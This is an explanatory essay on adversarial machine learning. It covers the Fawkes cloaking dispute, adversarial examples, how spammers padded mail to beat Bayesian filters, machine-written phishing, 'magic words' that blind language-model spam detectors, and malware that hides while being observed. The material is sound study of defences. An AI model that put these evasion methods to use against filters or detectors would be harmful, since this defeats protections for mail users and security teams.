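# Whether recognition systems absorb the tricks used against them, and how arms races in security develop

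## The dispute and the terms it needs

A recognition system is software that assigns an input to a class or an identity. A spam filter decides whether a message is junk, a malware detector decides whether a file is harmful, and a face matcher identifies the person in a photograph. People who want to evade these systems alter the inputs. Spammers misspell the words that filters look for, and fraudsters wear wigs in front of cameras. The companies and agencies that run the systems collect the altered inputs and train on them. The field that studies this contest is called adversarial machine learning, and one of its long-standing questions is whether such tricks gradually degrade a recognition system or become training data for it.

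In August 2020, two people took opposite views on whether recognition systems absorb the tricks used against them. A team at the University of Chicago had released Fawkes, free software that makes small changes ("cloaks") to people's photos before they post them, so that a face recognition model trained on those photos learns the wrong features for the person shown. Kashmir Hill, who wrote about the tool for *The New York Times*, asked Hoan Ton-That about it. Ton-That was then chief executive of Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photos from the web to build a face search tool for the police. He had tried cloaked pictures on the Clearview app and said they did not interfere with it. He also said Clearview could use such images to get better at making sense of altered pictures. He thought it was "almost certainly too late" for a tool like Fawkes because billions of unmodified photos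 were already online.

Ben Zhao, one of the two professors on the Fawkes team, answered in the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*. He likened Ton-That's idea to adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, and said it does not work against Fawkes. "Training his model on cloaked images will corrupt the model," he said, because the model cannot distinguish a person's cloaked photos from the uncloaked ones. He was not worried about the billions of older photos either, because they belong to many millions of different people, and a stranger's unaltered pictures do not weaken your cloak. Shawn Shan, a doctoral student who co-led the project, added that the cloak works when a person's cloaked photos outnumber the uncloaked ones.

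Ton-That and Zhao were both talking about training a recognition system on cloaked photos. On the most natural reading of Ton-That's remark, training on a cloaked photo labeled with the right name helps the system recognize the person despite the cloak. To Zhao, the same photo poisons the system because training links the wrong features to the right name. Much therefore depends on whether Clearview can pick out the cloaked photos when it trains, and whether it has enough clean photos of the same person.

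The dispute also conflates three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the people running a system can train it to recognize a given trick, so that the trick stops working. The second is whether the people trying to evade the system then find a new trick. The third is whether, after many rounds, the system makes fewer or more mistakes than it would have made if nobody had tried to fool it.

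A spam filter might absorb every trick within a week and still let through just as much spam, because spammers bring a new trick every week. A face matcher might get better at cloaked faces and slightly worse at ordinary ones. Ton-That spoke of learning the trick and claimed a gain in accuracy along with it. The Fawkes team made few promises about finding new tricks. Emily Wenger, its other student leader, called the contest a cat-and-mouse game. Zhao expected short-term countermeasures, though he thought image-altering tools would keep a significant role in the long run. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor whom Hill interviewed, was weary of seeing surveillance lead to countersurveillance and then to anti-countersurveillance.

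### Recognisers and evaders

The recogniser is the party that builds and runs a recognition system, whatever its motives. The evader is the party that wants the system to fail on certain inputs. The evader uses perturbations, which are changes to an input that are meant to mislead the system but do not alter what the input means to people.

Security researchers more often say "attacker" and "defender". These words are clear enough for spam but confusing for Fawkes. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) warn readers that the "attackers" are ordinary users protecting their photos and the "targets" are the companies tracking them. The abstract of a later critique by Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, first describes cloaking as a proposed "defense" against face recognition, then calls it an "attack" a few lines later.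 In the last sentence, "defense" refers to the face recognition company's response to cloaking, which destroys users' privacy if it succeeds.

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so hardening it against one also hardens it against the other. The paper describes a "not-so-hypothetical" scenario in which a state uses face recognition against a peaceful protest and the protesters put on masks. The state adopts methods that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns designed to confuse the software, the state installs a toolkit that resists such patterns, and the protesters move on to specially printed glasses. The state then gives up on faces and identifies people by their gait or irises. Each of the state's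 moves would usually be called a "defence", but the protesters end up under closer surveillance than before.

Researchers in the field seldom raise this. In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required papers to include a "broader impact" statement, and *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examines the 88 statements from papers on attacks and defences. In 38 of them the writers treated attackers as bad and defenders as good, in 8 they rejected that view, and in 42 they took no clear position. Most of the statements (58) did little more than restate the paper's conclusions, so they are weak evidence of what the researchers believe on reflection, but probably decent evidence of what they assume without argument.

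### Evasion and poisoning

An evader can act at two moments. Evasion means altering an input when the system evaluates it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the identity-checking service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. He changed his appearance without altering the system itself.

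Poisoning means altering or planting data that the system will later train on or compare against. With Fawkes, for example, the user alters photos today, and months later, when a street camera captures the user's unaltered face, the system returns the wrong name. Zhao compared the cloaked photo to a Trojan Horse in remarks that ID Tech Wire published the same August.

Hill tried out Fawkes by uploading original and cloaked family photos to Facebook, which tagged Hill in the original but not in the cloaked version. This was a test of evasion, which Hill said was not what the tool was designed for. To make sure it worked, Shan had to make the changes so extreme that they were visible, and Hill's three-year-old daughter seemed to have facial hair. Ton-That then ran a version of the same experiment on Clearview's app and found that the cloaks did not interfere. His finding was therefore about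 evasion, while Zhao's reply was about poisoning. The two men disagreed about the effect of training on cloaked photos, but neither Hill nor the university reported a trial in which Clearview did that.

### Adversarial examples

Fawkes and much of the research around it build on the discovery that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong while a person notices little or nothing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to find the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a different label of their choosing. This worked on every network they studied and every image they tried. Photographs that the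 image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly were labelled "ostrich" after changes too faint to see. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of the answers right. Some altered images also fooled networks that had played no part in making them, a property known as transfer, though error rates in those networks ranged from 2% to 87%. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy's team with first observing the effect. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, dispute that kind of dating, since researchers had fooled simpler, linear spam filters with a few careful edits as early as 2004.

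*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show how tiny changes can have a large effect. Such a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the evader may shift each value by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice is to shift every value by exactly $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, so even a tiny $\epsilon$ can move it a long way when $n$ is large. A colour photo 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and $\epsilon$ is 0.007 (roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, on the scale used by one of the networks they attacked), the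 score moves by about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. Their attack relies on this. It moves every pixel once, by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the network's error. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, it fooled one digit-reading network 89.4% of the time. The success of such a simple method is good evidence for the linear account, though not proof. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

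### Errors and accuracy

A recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm or match that should not have happened, such as a genuine invoice sent to the junk folder or a stranger identified as a suspect. A false negative is a miss, such as spam that reaches the inbox or a wanted person the system fails to recognize. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam, and flags 95, of which 5 are legitimate. It has made 5 false positives and 10 false negatives, and its accuracy, the share of messages it classified correctly, is 98.5%. A filter that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, so an operator learns little from an accuracy figure without the two error counts.

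Evaders usually want a false negative, but they can cause both errors at once. When a model trained on cloaked photos labels a user's real face with another person's name, it has missed the user and wrongly matched somebody else. (A system that requires a minimum similarity before it names anyone may simply return no match.)

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated class of attacks. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless unless that class is stated. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit-reading network of a kind that misread fewer than 1% of ordinary digits, so its clean accuracy was around 99%. Its robust accuracy against their one-step attack at an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 was 10.6%. That figure would have been higher against a weaker attack and quite possibly lower against a better-designed one.

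Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack. They describe two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate when nobody attacks but less accurate once the perturbations are large enough. A buyer who compared only their accuracy without attacks would choose that one, which might be the worse choice if the system were attacked.

The amount of regret depends on how often evaders turn up. For example, a fragile system might have 99% clean and 10% robust accuracy, and a sturdier one 97% and 60%. If evaders perturb one input in a hundred, the fragile system gets 98.1% of all inputs right and the sturdier one 96.6%. If they perturb one in ten, the fragile system gets 90.1% right and the sturdier one 93.3%. The two break even when evaders perturb just under 4% of inputs. Evaders choose that share, partly based on which system they face.

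## Spam filters and the tricks they learned

Email spam shows the arms race in a simple form because people carried out nearly every step by hand in the early 2000s. Suppose a man who sells pills by email notices that messages containing the word "Viagra" no longer bring in orders. He types "Vigara" instead, and the orders resume. A programmer who sells bulk-mail software hears about the trick and adds a feature that misspells chosen words, so hundreds of spammers can use it without having to think of it themselves. Recipients complain or forward the messages to someone who collects spam. One collector kept a public catalogue called the Spammers' Compendium. He explained in Virus Bulletin's *SPUTR* (2006) that its entries came from volunteers and from his own spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam.

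A programmer working on the filter then writes a rule. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had one that matched "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". Each of its several hundred rules had a score, and the filter classed a message as spam if the scores of the matching rules totalled more than a threshold, usually 5. Mail administrators install the new release, "Vigara" stops working, and the pill seller tries putting spaces between the letters. This cycle of catching attacks, labelling them, updating the system and deploying it again is the retraining loop.

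Jeremy Bowers, a programmer who wrote about spam on his weblog in 2002, described the same cycle in *Arms Race*. He thought the turning point came when a large internet provider adopted a technique, because that cut spammers off from the few people who buy things. The spammers then found a way round it and told each other, and the defenders eventually abandoned the technique for a new one. Bowers admitted that he was working from scanty hints about how spammers behave, but he had a concrete reason to think they could adapt quickly. He pointed out in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* that anyone could download SpamAssassin, which listed the reasons for each verdict, so a spammer could keep editing a message until it passed.

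### Counting words instead of writing rules

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to filter spam from his own mail. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, reported that searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his honest mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more honest mail. He switched to a program that counted words, called a Bayesian filter after Bayes' rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, credits two papers from a 1998 conference with trying the method earlier.

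Graham's program counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 honest ones, including their headers and HTML code, and estimated the probability that a message containing that word was spam. For a new message, it combined the fifteen probabilities furthest from 50% and classed the message as spam if the result was above 90%. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no honest mail. It also found clues that he would never have written a rule for. The code "ff0000", which makes HTML text bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, and "Lisp", a programming language he often discussed, was very strong evidence that a message was honest. He wanted every user to have a "delete as spam" button, so that each deletion would add a labelled example and the filter would keep up with new spam without a programmer.

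The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{message})}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{honest})}$$

The fraction for each word $w_i$ is its likelihood ratio, the share of spam containing the word divided by the share of legitimate mail containing it. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated probability that the message is spam, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Multiplying the ratios assumes that words occur independently, which is false, but the filters work well enough anyway.

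In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. A message offering cheap loans contains three suspicious words, which are 10, 6 and 3 times as common in spam as in honest mail. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 180 to 1, and the filter blocks the message. The spammer then adds five words that are common in office mail, such as "agenda" and "Thursday". Each appears in 10% of honest mail and 3% of spam, so each multiplies the odds by 0.3. The odds fall to $180\times0.3^5$, or about 0.44, which is a spam probability of 30%, and the message passes.

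Recipients mark the padded message as spam, and the filter updates its word counts. If about one spam in twenty now carries the padding, the share of spam containing each of the five words rises from 3% to about 8%, and the ratio moves from 0.3 to 0.8. The odds for the same message are now $180\times0.8^5$, or about 59 to 1, so the filter catches it without anyone having to write a rule.

However, the five words are now much weaker evidence that a message is honest, and honest people still use them. Suppose a genuine invoice contains the same five office words, plus some salesy wording with combined odds of 30 to 1 in favor of spam. Before retraining, the invoice's odds of being spam were 0.07 to 1. Afterwards they are 9.8 to 1, a probability of 91%, so the filter sends it to the junk folder.

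Disguising a bad word can make spam easier to catch. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reports that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, or odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. The gap was unusually wide because much of his legitimate mail was about spam. A misspelling that only spammers use is better evidence than the word it hides, so a filter that learns it becomes stronger. Padding, however, consists of words that honest people need, so a filter that learns to distrust them loses some of its ability to recognize legitimate mail.

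### How well padding worked

Graham found that the padding he received in 2003, mostly random dictionary words and passages from books, had little effect. Better-chosen words were much more effective. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu took a short spam that two free filters recognised and made 1,000 versions of it, each with 100 common English words added at random. One filter, SpamBayes, classed 943 of them as honest mail. The other, CRM114, let none through. Wittel and Wu then trained SpamBayes on the original spam, and 735 versions still passed. This was a weak form of retraining, because a filter in use would also receive the padded versions.

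In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek attacked two filters, using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. One was a Bayesian filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which sets the weights of all words jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) traces that finding to a 2004 experiment. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. A spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 112 words against the Bayesian filter or 149 against the maximum entropy filter.

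A spammer with an account on the system could do even better by sending test messages and noting which ones arrived. After about 62,000 tests, 29 words were enough against the Bayesian filter, and after about 69,000 tests, 9 words were enough against the maximum entropy filter. The maximum entropy filter was easier to fool, although it was more accurate on ordinary mail.

Lowd and Meek then padded the spam in one batch of 5,000 messages, retrained both filters on it with extra weight, and tested them on another 5,000. Before retraining, padding had cut the spam blocked by 63% to 87% for the Bayesian filter and by more than 99% for the other. After retraining, both blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. Lowd and Meek compared the filters at the same false positive rate, 10%, so the harm to legitimate mail in the invoice example seems to have been small when averaged over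 everyone's mail.

The test's weak point is that the padding in both batches came from the same lists of 1,000 words. A spammer with a new list would start the cycle of attack and retraining again, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They saw no better remedy. They doubted an alternative filter by Dalvi and colleagues, which was designed to anticipate the spammer's best move, because it assumed the spammer knew everything except that the filter had changed.

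### Six filters and twelve years of spam

The cycle looks much the same over many rounds. For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran 2,223,353 messages, caught by spam traps between 1998 and 2010, through six versions of SpamAssassin released between October 2002 and June 2009. They switched off the blacklist rules because they could not recover what the lists had contained in each year. For each message, they counted the release with the most matching rules as the best. Ranking by total score gave similar results.

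Every release except the oldest, which had no earlier release to be compared with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 2.6.4, from July 2003, did best on 2002 spam. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best release for more than 65% of 2006 spam but less than 30% of 2007 spam.

Calais Guerra and colleagues took this as a sign that spammers drop a tactic once a SpamAssassin release exposes it. That is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even if no spammer had looked at the filter. Its developers wrote each release from spam they had already seen, so any steady change in spam would make a release work best on spam from before it came out. For most rules, though, the trick became rarer after the release that first detected it, which is better evidence that spammers reacted.

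Some tricks nearly vanished and others carried on. Pu and Webb, who had studied spam with a single SpamAssassin release in 2006, borrowed two terms from biology for this. Extinction means that a trick's share of spam falls to zero or close to it. Coexistence means that the trick persists although filters detect it. These are some of the cases that Calais Guerra and colleagues listed:

| What the rule looked for | Release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
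|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line all in capitals | 2.4.3 (2002) | 13% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2.4.3 (2002) | 23% | 4% |
| Invalid Outlook-style message number | 2.6.4 (2003) | 23% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2.6.4 (2003) | 1% | 5% |
| Sending machine's greeting looks like a home connection's address | 3.0.0 (2004) | 1% | 7% |
| Sending machine's greeting names no domain | 3.3.0 (2009) | 3% | 9% |

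The tricks that died out were ones spammers could drop with little loss, such as shouting in the subject line. The greetings in the last two rows come from the machine that sends the mail. Spammers were increasingly sending from hijacked home computers, so they probably could not remove that evidence without giving up the computers.

Pu and Webb argued that filters ended the practice of hiding words inside HTML code. Calais Guerra and colleagues later agreed, citing the rules against it that SpamAssassin introduced in release 3.0.0. But the decline began at the end of 2003 and that release came out in June 2004, so if a filter started the decline, it must have been a different one.

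Estimates of how common extinction is also depend on how it is defined. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that Pu and Webb classed 48% of tricks as extinct, 13% as coexisting and 39% as having a more complicated history. When they repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, they got 51%, 31% and 18%. Their formula for extinction also counts tricks that were hardly ever present, so the share of tricks that spammers adopted and then dropped is probably less than half.

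Old tricks could come back, too. Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages by which of six SpamAssassin releases would have flagged them. About 41% were old-fashioned spam that most releases caught. Another 36% mostly got past the first four releases, but the last two caught nearly all of them. About 12% got past all but the newest release, and the remaining 11% mostly got past all six. This last group was common before 2002 and then dwindled. SpamAssassin's developers seem to have written rules only for kinds of spam that made up at least a tenth of the total, and the rules for this kind were gone by 2002. Its share was rising slowly again towards 2010.

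Something similar may have happened after the 2009 release, for which the developers removed 253 rules and added 92. In 2010 the share of spam that the 2007 release would have detected best rose again. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed the missing rules. Some spammers may also never have stopped using the old tricks, since the archive contains several generations of spam in every year, some of it probably from people still running old bulk-mail software.

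Researchers in one study suggested combining old filters with new ones. Each extra rule could block genuine messages, but their study contained no honest mail, so it could not measure how often this would happen. Research on statistical filters offers some support for keeping what filters learned from old mail. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured how often a filter rates an honest message as more spam-like than a spam message. The error rate was at least five times higher with training mail six or seven months old, but still small, at 0.1% to 0.2% of comparisons, compared with 0.02% for fresh training mail.

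*Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Bhuthegowda, 2018) found that filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 stayed accurate on most other years between 2000 and 2016, and that a filter trained on all the years did best. But all the legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, so the filters may have partly learned to recognize Enron's mail. For example, "dave" and "daren" were among the words that most strongly marked a message as legitimate.

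### Bowers's forecast

In November 2002, three months after Graham's essay, Bowers predicted in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* that Bayesian filters would stop working within a year of wide deployment. In *Arms Race* he narrowed this to three months after a major internet provider adopted them.

He thought that Bayesian filtering was about the best that text classification could do, so nothing could replace it once it failed. He argued that spammers would build their own Bayesian filters from publicly available mail and rewrite each message until it passed. Such a message would contain no obvious sign of spam, so it would also get past every other filter and anyone skimming subject lines. If the recipient marked it as spam, the filter would learn to distrust phrases like "I think you should consider" and would misclassify more honest mail.

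Critics replied that each person's filter has a different vocabulary, so a message that gets past the spammer's filter need not get past anyone else's. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two*, Bowers answered that personal words make up a tiny part of a filter's vocabulary, and guessed that at least 80% to 90% of such messages would get through anyway. Peters offered some evidence for the critics in *OT*, a message to a Python mailing list, where he wrote that a single filter for a mixed group of users worked much less well than one for a narrow audience. For a mailing list about one programming language, the error rate was too low to measure on some 20,000 legitimate messages and 14,000 spams. But nobody had written those spams to get past that filter, as Bowers feared spammers would.

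In August 2003 Graham was still catching more than 99.7% of his spam, even though AOL had released Bayesian filters and some spammers had begun designing mail to get past them. About four years after making his forecast, Bowers wrote in *The War On Spam* that he had been wrong, because spammers were not clever enough to attack the filters properly. The best attempts he had seen used random words and phrases from Shakespeare, and he thought anyone who could do better would find legal work that paid more. He still doubted that filters could survive a well-chosen poisoning attack.

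Bowers's own experiment fits this explanation. According to the weblog Workbench, he built an editor that helped rewrite spam to get past a Bayesian filter. Writing the program was easy, but rewriting one Nigerian scam letter took him many hours. Graham had noticed the same obstacle. Skilled programmers wrote the bulk-mail software, but ordinary spammers wrote the sales pitches. The software could misspell words or add random ones, but it couldn't rewrite a pitch in innocent language. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. He also expected bland pitches to sell less, which would drive some spammers out of business. Lowd and Meek showed that an effective attack existed, so I think the forecast was wrong mainly about how much work spammers would put in.

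### Pictures of text

Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that adaptive filters had worked for several years and that their makers had grown lazy. Spammers then found an easier way around the statistics by attacking the parser, the part of a filter that cuts a message into words. Word counts differ from one user to the next, but every copy of a program cuts up text in the same way, so a trick a spammer finds by trial and error works on all of them.

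Image spam puts the sales pitch in a picture surrounded by harmless text, so the filter has no suspicious words to count. In 2003 Graham found such messages easy to catch because of their HTML code and link. Mail providers later blocked pictures that loaded from the web, so spammers put the pictures inside the message. Providers compared pictures across messages to spot copies, and spammers altered each copy slightly at random. Software that reads text in pictures was too slow to run on every message. Retraining the filter does not help much here, because the parser discards the evidence before the counting starts. Zdziarski's solution was to let the filter try different places to split the text and keep the splits that gave the most telling fragments. He gave examples of useful fragments, such as "igh" from "H-IGH Interest", but no figures for how much more spam the method caught.

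### Machine-written mail

Rewriting a pitch no longer takes many hours. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more than 600 different spear-phishing messages to British members of parliament for a fraction of a cent each. Spear-phishing messages are fraudulent emails written for one particular person, which earlier fraudsters seldom took the trouble to write. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), emails that language models wrote from people's social media posts scored 75% to 92% for personalisation, depending on the model, while real phishing emails from an industry archive scored 8.6%. Language models did the scoring, and some of the recent emails in the archive may themselves be machine-written.

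Existing filters do worse on phishing mail that language models have rephrased, though they still catch most of it. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested filters on 1,200 messages before and after language models rephrased the phishing among them. In the harder of two versions of the test, Gmail's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 88.0% and SpamAssassin's from 95.8% to 86.5%. All of the loss came from missed phishing. Gmail's misses rose from 11 to 117, while its false positives stayed at 27. Nobody had yet reported the rephrased messages as phishing, so the results are weak evidence of how the filters would do after retraining.

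A filter may recognise much machine-written phishing without having trained on any. The detector in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* trained only on older phishing and honest mail, yet it reached an F1 score of 91% on a small test with 333 machine-written spear-phishing messages. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.) My guess is that the detector still worked because a fraudster has to ask for something, usually a click or a payment, however well the message is written.

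Padding can still fool spam detectors built on language models. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes detectors built on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, that classified about 99% of one mail collection correctly. When the experimenters put certain "magic words" at the start of each spam message, the detectors flagged none of them. The same words were less effective further down the message.

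Google reports that Gmail detects 99.9% of spam. This is compatible with the 88% in the rephrasing test because most spam is crude and sent in bulk. If one spam message in a thousand were targeted, a filter that caught all the bulk spam and missed every targeted message would still detect 99.9%.

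## Malware and detectors that automated each other

Spammers could misspell words automatically, but they could not automatically rewrite a sales pitch. Virus writers could automate more, because a computer virus copies itself from one program to another and can include code that changes every copy. By the mid-1990s, they had automated their disguises, and antivirus companies had automated much of the work of detecting the disguised viruses. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how this happened. Nachenberg was an engineer at Symantec, which sold antivirus software, so his account comes from the defenders' side.

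### From signatures to emulation

The first viruses spread identical copies of themselves. An antivirus researcher took a new virus apart, picked out a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy and was unique to that virus, and added this "signature" to the list that a scanner looked for in each file. One analysis let scanners catch that virus on every customer's computer. But scanning hundreds of kilobytes of programs for hundreds of signatures took a long time on an early PC. By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then the standard PC operating system. Antivirus companies sped up their scanners by reading only the beginning and end of each program, where most viruses put themselves, and later only the code that ran first.

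Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus scrambles its main body, usually with a new key for each infection, so a signature taken from the body is useless. The writer only had to add a short routine to unscramble the body. But that routine never changed and usually contained 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, so researchers used those as the signature instead. Short signatures are more likely to appear in harmless programs by chance, so scanners tried to decrypt the body before raising an alarm. This often worked because most viruses used simple encryption.

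Virus writers next began to vary the unscrambling routine too. A virus that changed its own code at random would usually crash the program it had infected, and the user would notice. Some writers therefore built mutation engines, which are programs that a virus carries and uses to write a new, working routine at every infection. These viruses are called polymorphic. A complex engine took weeks or months to write, but it could then produce new disguises with no further work, in some cases billions of billions of billions of them. Defenders had to write a separate detection program for each of the harder viruses, which took a trained researcher days or months. These programs slowed the scanner, and they caused false alarms because some disguised routines looked much like legitimate code. Many companies couldn't spare the engineers for what was still a small minority of viruses.

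Defenders responded with a technique called generic decryption. However a polymorphic virus disguises itself, it must unscramble its body before it can do anything, and the body is the same in every copy. The scanner therefore runs a suspect file inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. The simulator was hard to build and slowed the scan of every file, though nearly all files were clean. But researchers could now add a new polymorphic virus to the scanner in minutes or hours, so virus writers gained much less than before from months of work on a mutation engine.

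The scanner's weak point was deciding when to stop simulating a file. Five minutes per file would have caught almost all polymorphic viruses, but users would not have waited that long. A virus could get through by wasting time until the scanner gave up, and only then unscrambling itself. Nachenberg compared this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. A virus could also be written for an older processor that the simulator did not imitate, and simulating every processor would have made the scanner too slow to use. Nachenberg thought that antivirus companies had polymorphic viruses under control but were far from defeating viruses in general.

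### Sharing samples and watching behaviour

Researchers need a sample of a virus before they can write a signature for it, so antivirus companies worked on getting samples faster. In 1997 IBM was preparing to pilot a system that would notice an unknown virus on a customer's computer, work out how to detect and remove it, and send out the remedy within minutes. Security companies now exchange files under sharing agreements. They and independent researchers also use VirusTotal, a public service that checks submitted files against about 70 antivirus products and keeps the results.

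Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, used VirusTotal to build a collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing malware detectors. Every day from September 2023 to December 2024, they listed the files that people had submitted for the first time and collected antivirus verdicts within 24 hours and again at least 90 days later. They found 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that at least five unrelated products called malicious on a later scan, a month or more after the first submission. This is the retraining loop at work across a whole industry, although the later scans don't show how quickly the products caught up.

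Under the same procedure, Joyce and colleagues labelled a file as harmless if no product flagged it on the later scan, so any malware that every product still missed went into the collection as harmless software. A detector trained on those labels would learn to let it through. This can happen without anybody planting misleading samples.

*Trident* (2026) cites research which found that malware authors often submit early versions of their work to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise the code until nothing detects it. VirusTotal serves the same purpose as the spammer's test account in Lowd and Meek's experiment, but it returns the verdicts of 70 detectors at once. Each test also gives defenders a copy of the unfinished malware. Authors who want to avoid that have to buy the antivirus products and test on private machines.

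Many security products also look at what a program does after it starts, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. Companies sell this as endpoint detection and response (EDR). It extends the idea behind generic decryption, because malware has to do something harmful eventually, however it looks on disk. It also has the same weakness, which is that malware may not do anything harmful while it is being watched. *Moirae* (2026) describes a detector that runs Android apps and interprets their behaviour. On apps from 2021, the detector caught only about 77% of the malware, partly because some apps misbehave only under conditions that did not arise during the test run.

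### How learned detectors age

Antivirus products still use signatures, but many also use classifiers that learn from labelled files, much as Graham's spam filter did. The developer turns each file into a list of features, such as the permissions an Android app requests and the system functions it calls. The classifier can then catch malware that no researcher has analysed, provided it resembles something in the training data. But both malware and ordinary software change, so a classifier that nobody updates gradually gets worse.

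For a long time, researchers missed how much worse detectors perform over time because of the way they ran their tests. Published F1 scores for Android malware reached 0.99, which makes the problem look solved. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that many tests had let classifiers train on apps newer than the ones they were tested on. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the argument in an extended *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. About 10% of these were malware, roughly matching various estimates for Android apps in general. They tested two detectors that used the same features, a simple linear one called Drebin and a neural network called DeepDrebin.

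The researchers first tested the detectors in the usual way, mixing the apps from all five years, training on nine tenths of them and testing on the rest. They repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested on every app. Drebin's F1 score was 0.85 and DeepDrebin's was 0.84. Then they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018, since a company using a detector has to train it on past apps and run it on later ones. The scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and in the mixed test the training data nearly always included a relative of each malicious app. Some of the fall probably came from training on one year of apps instead of most of the apps from five years.

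Kan and colleagues also showed how much a detector's score depends on the share of malware in the test. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.71. If 900 of the apps are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 score is 0.89. Drebin and DeepDrebin each scored 0.98 when malware made up nine tenths of both the training and test apps and all the years were mixed together.

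Even tests that respect the time order can give different results. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran five detectors on two collections of Android apps covering the same years, and all five did consistently better on one of them. Among other differences, that collection counted an app as malware only if 15 VirusTotal products flagged it, while the other required 4. Malware that many products recognise is probably easier to detect. Chow and colleagues also reported that old malware keeps coming back, and industry partners confirmed that they still saw it years after it first appeared. The same thing happened in the spam archive. A test built only from the newest malware might therefore exaggerate how quickly a detector becomes useless.

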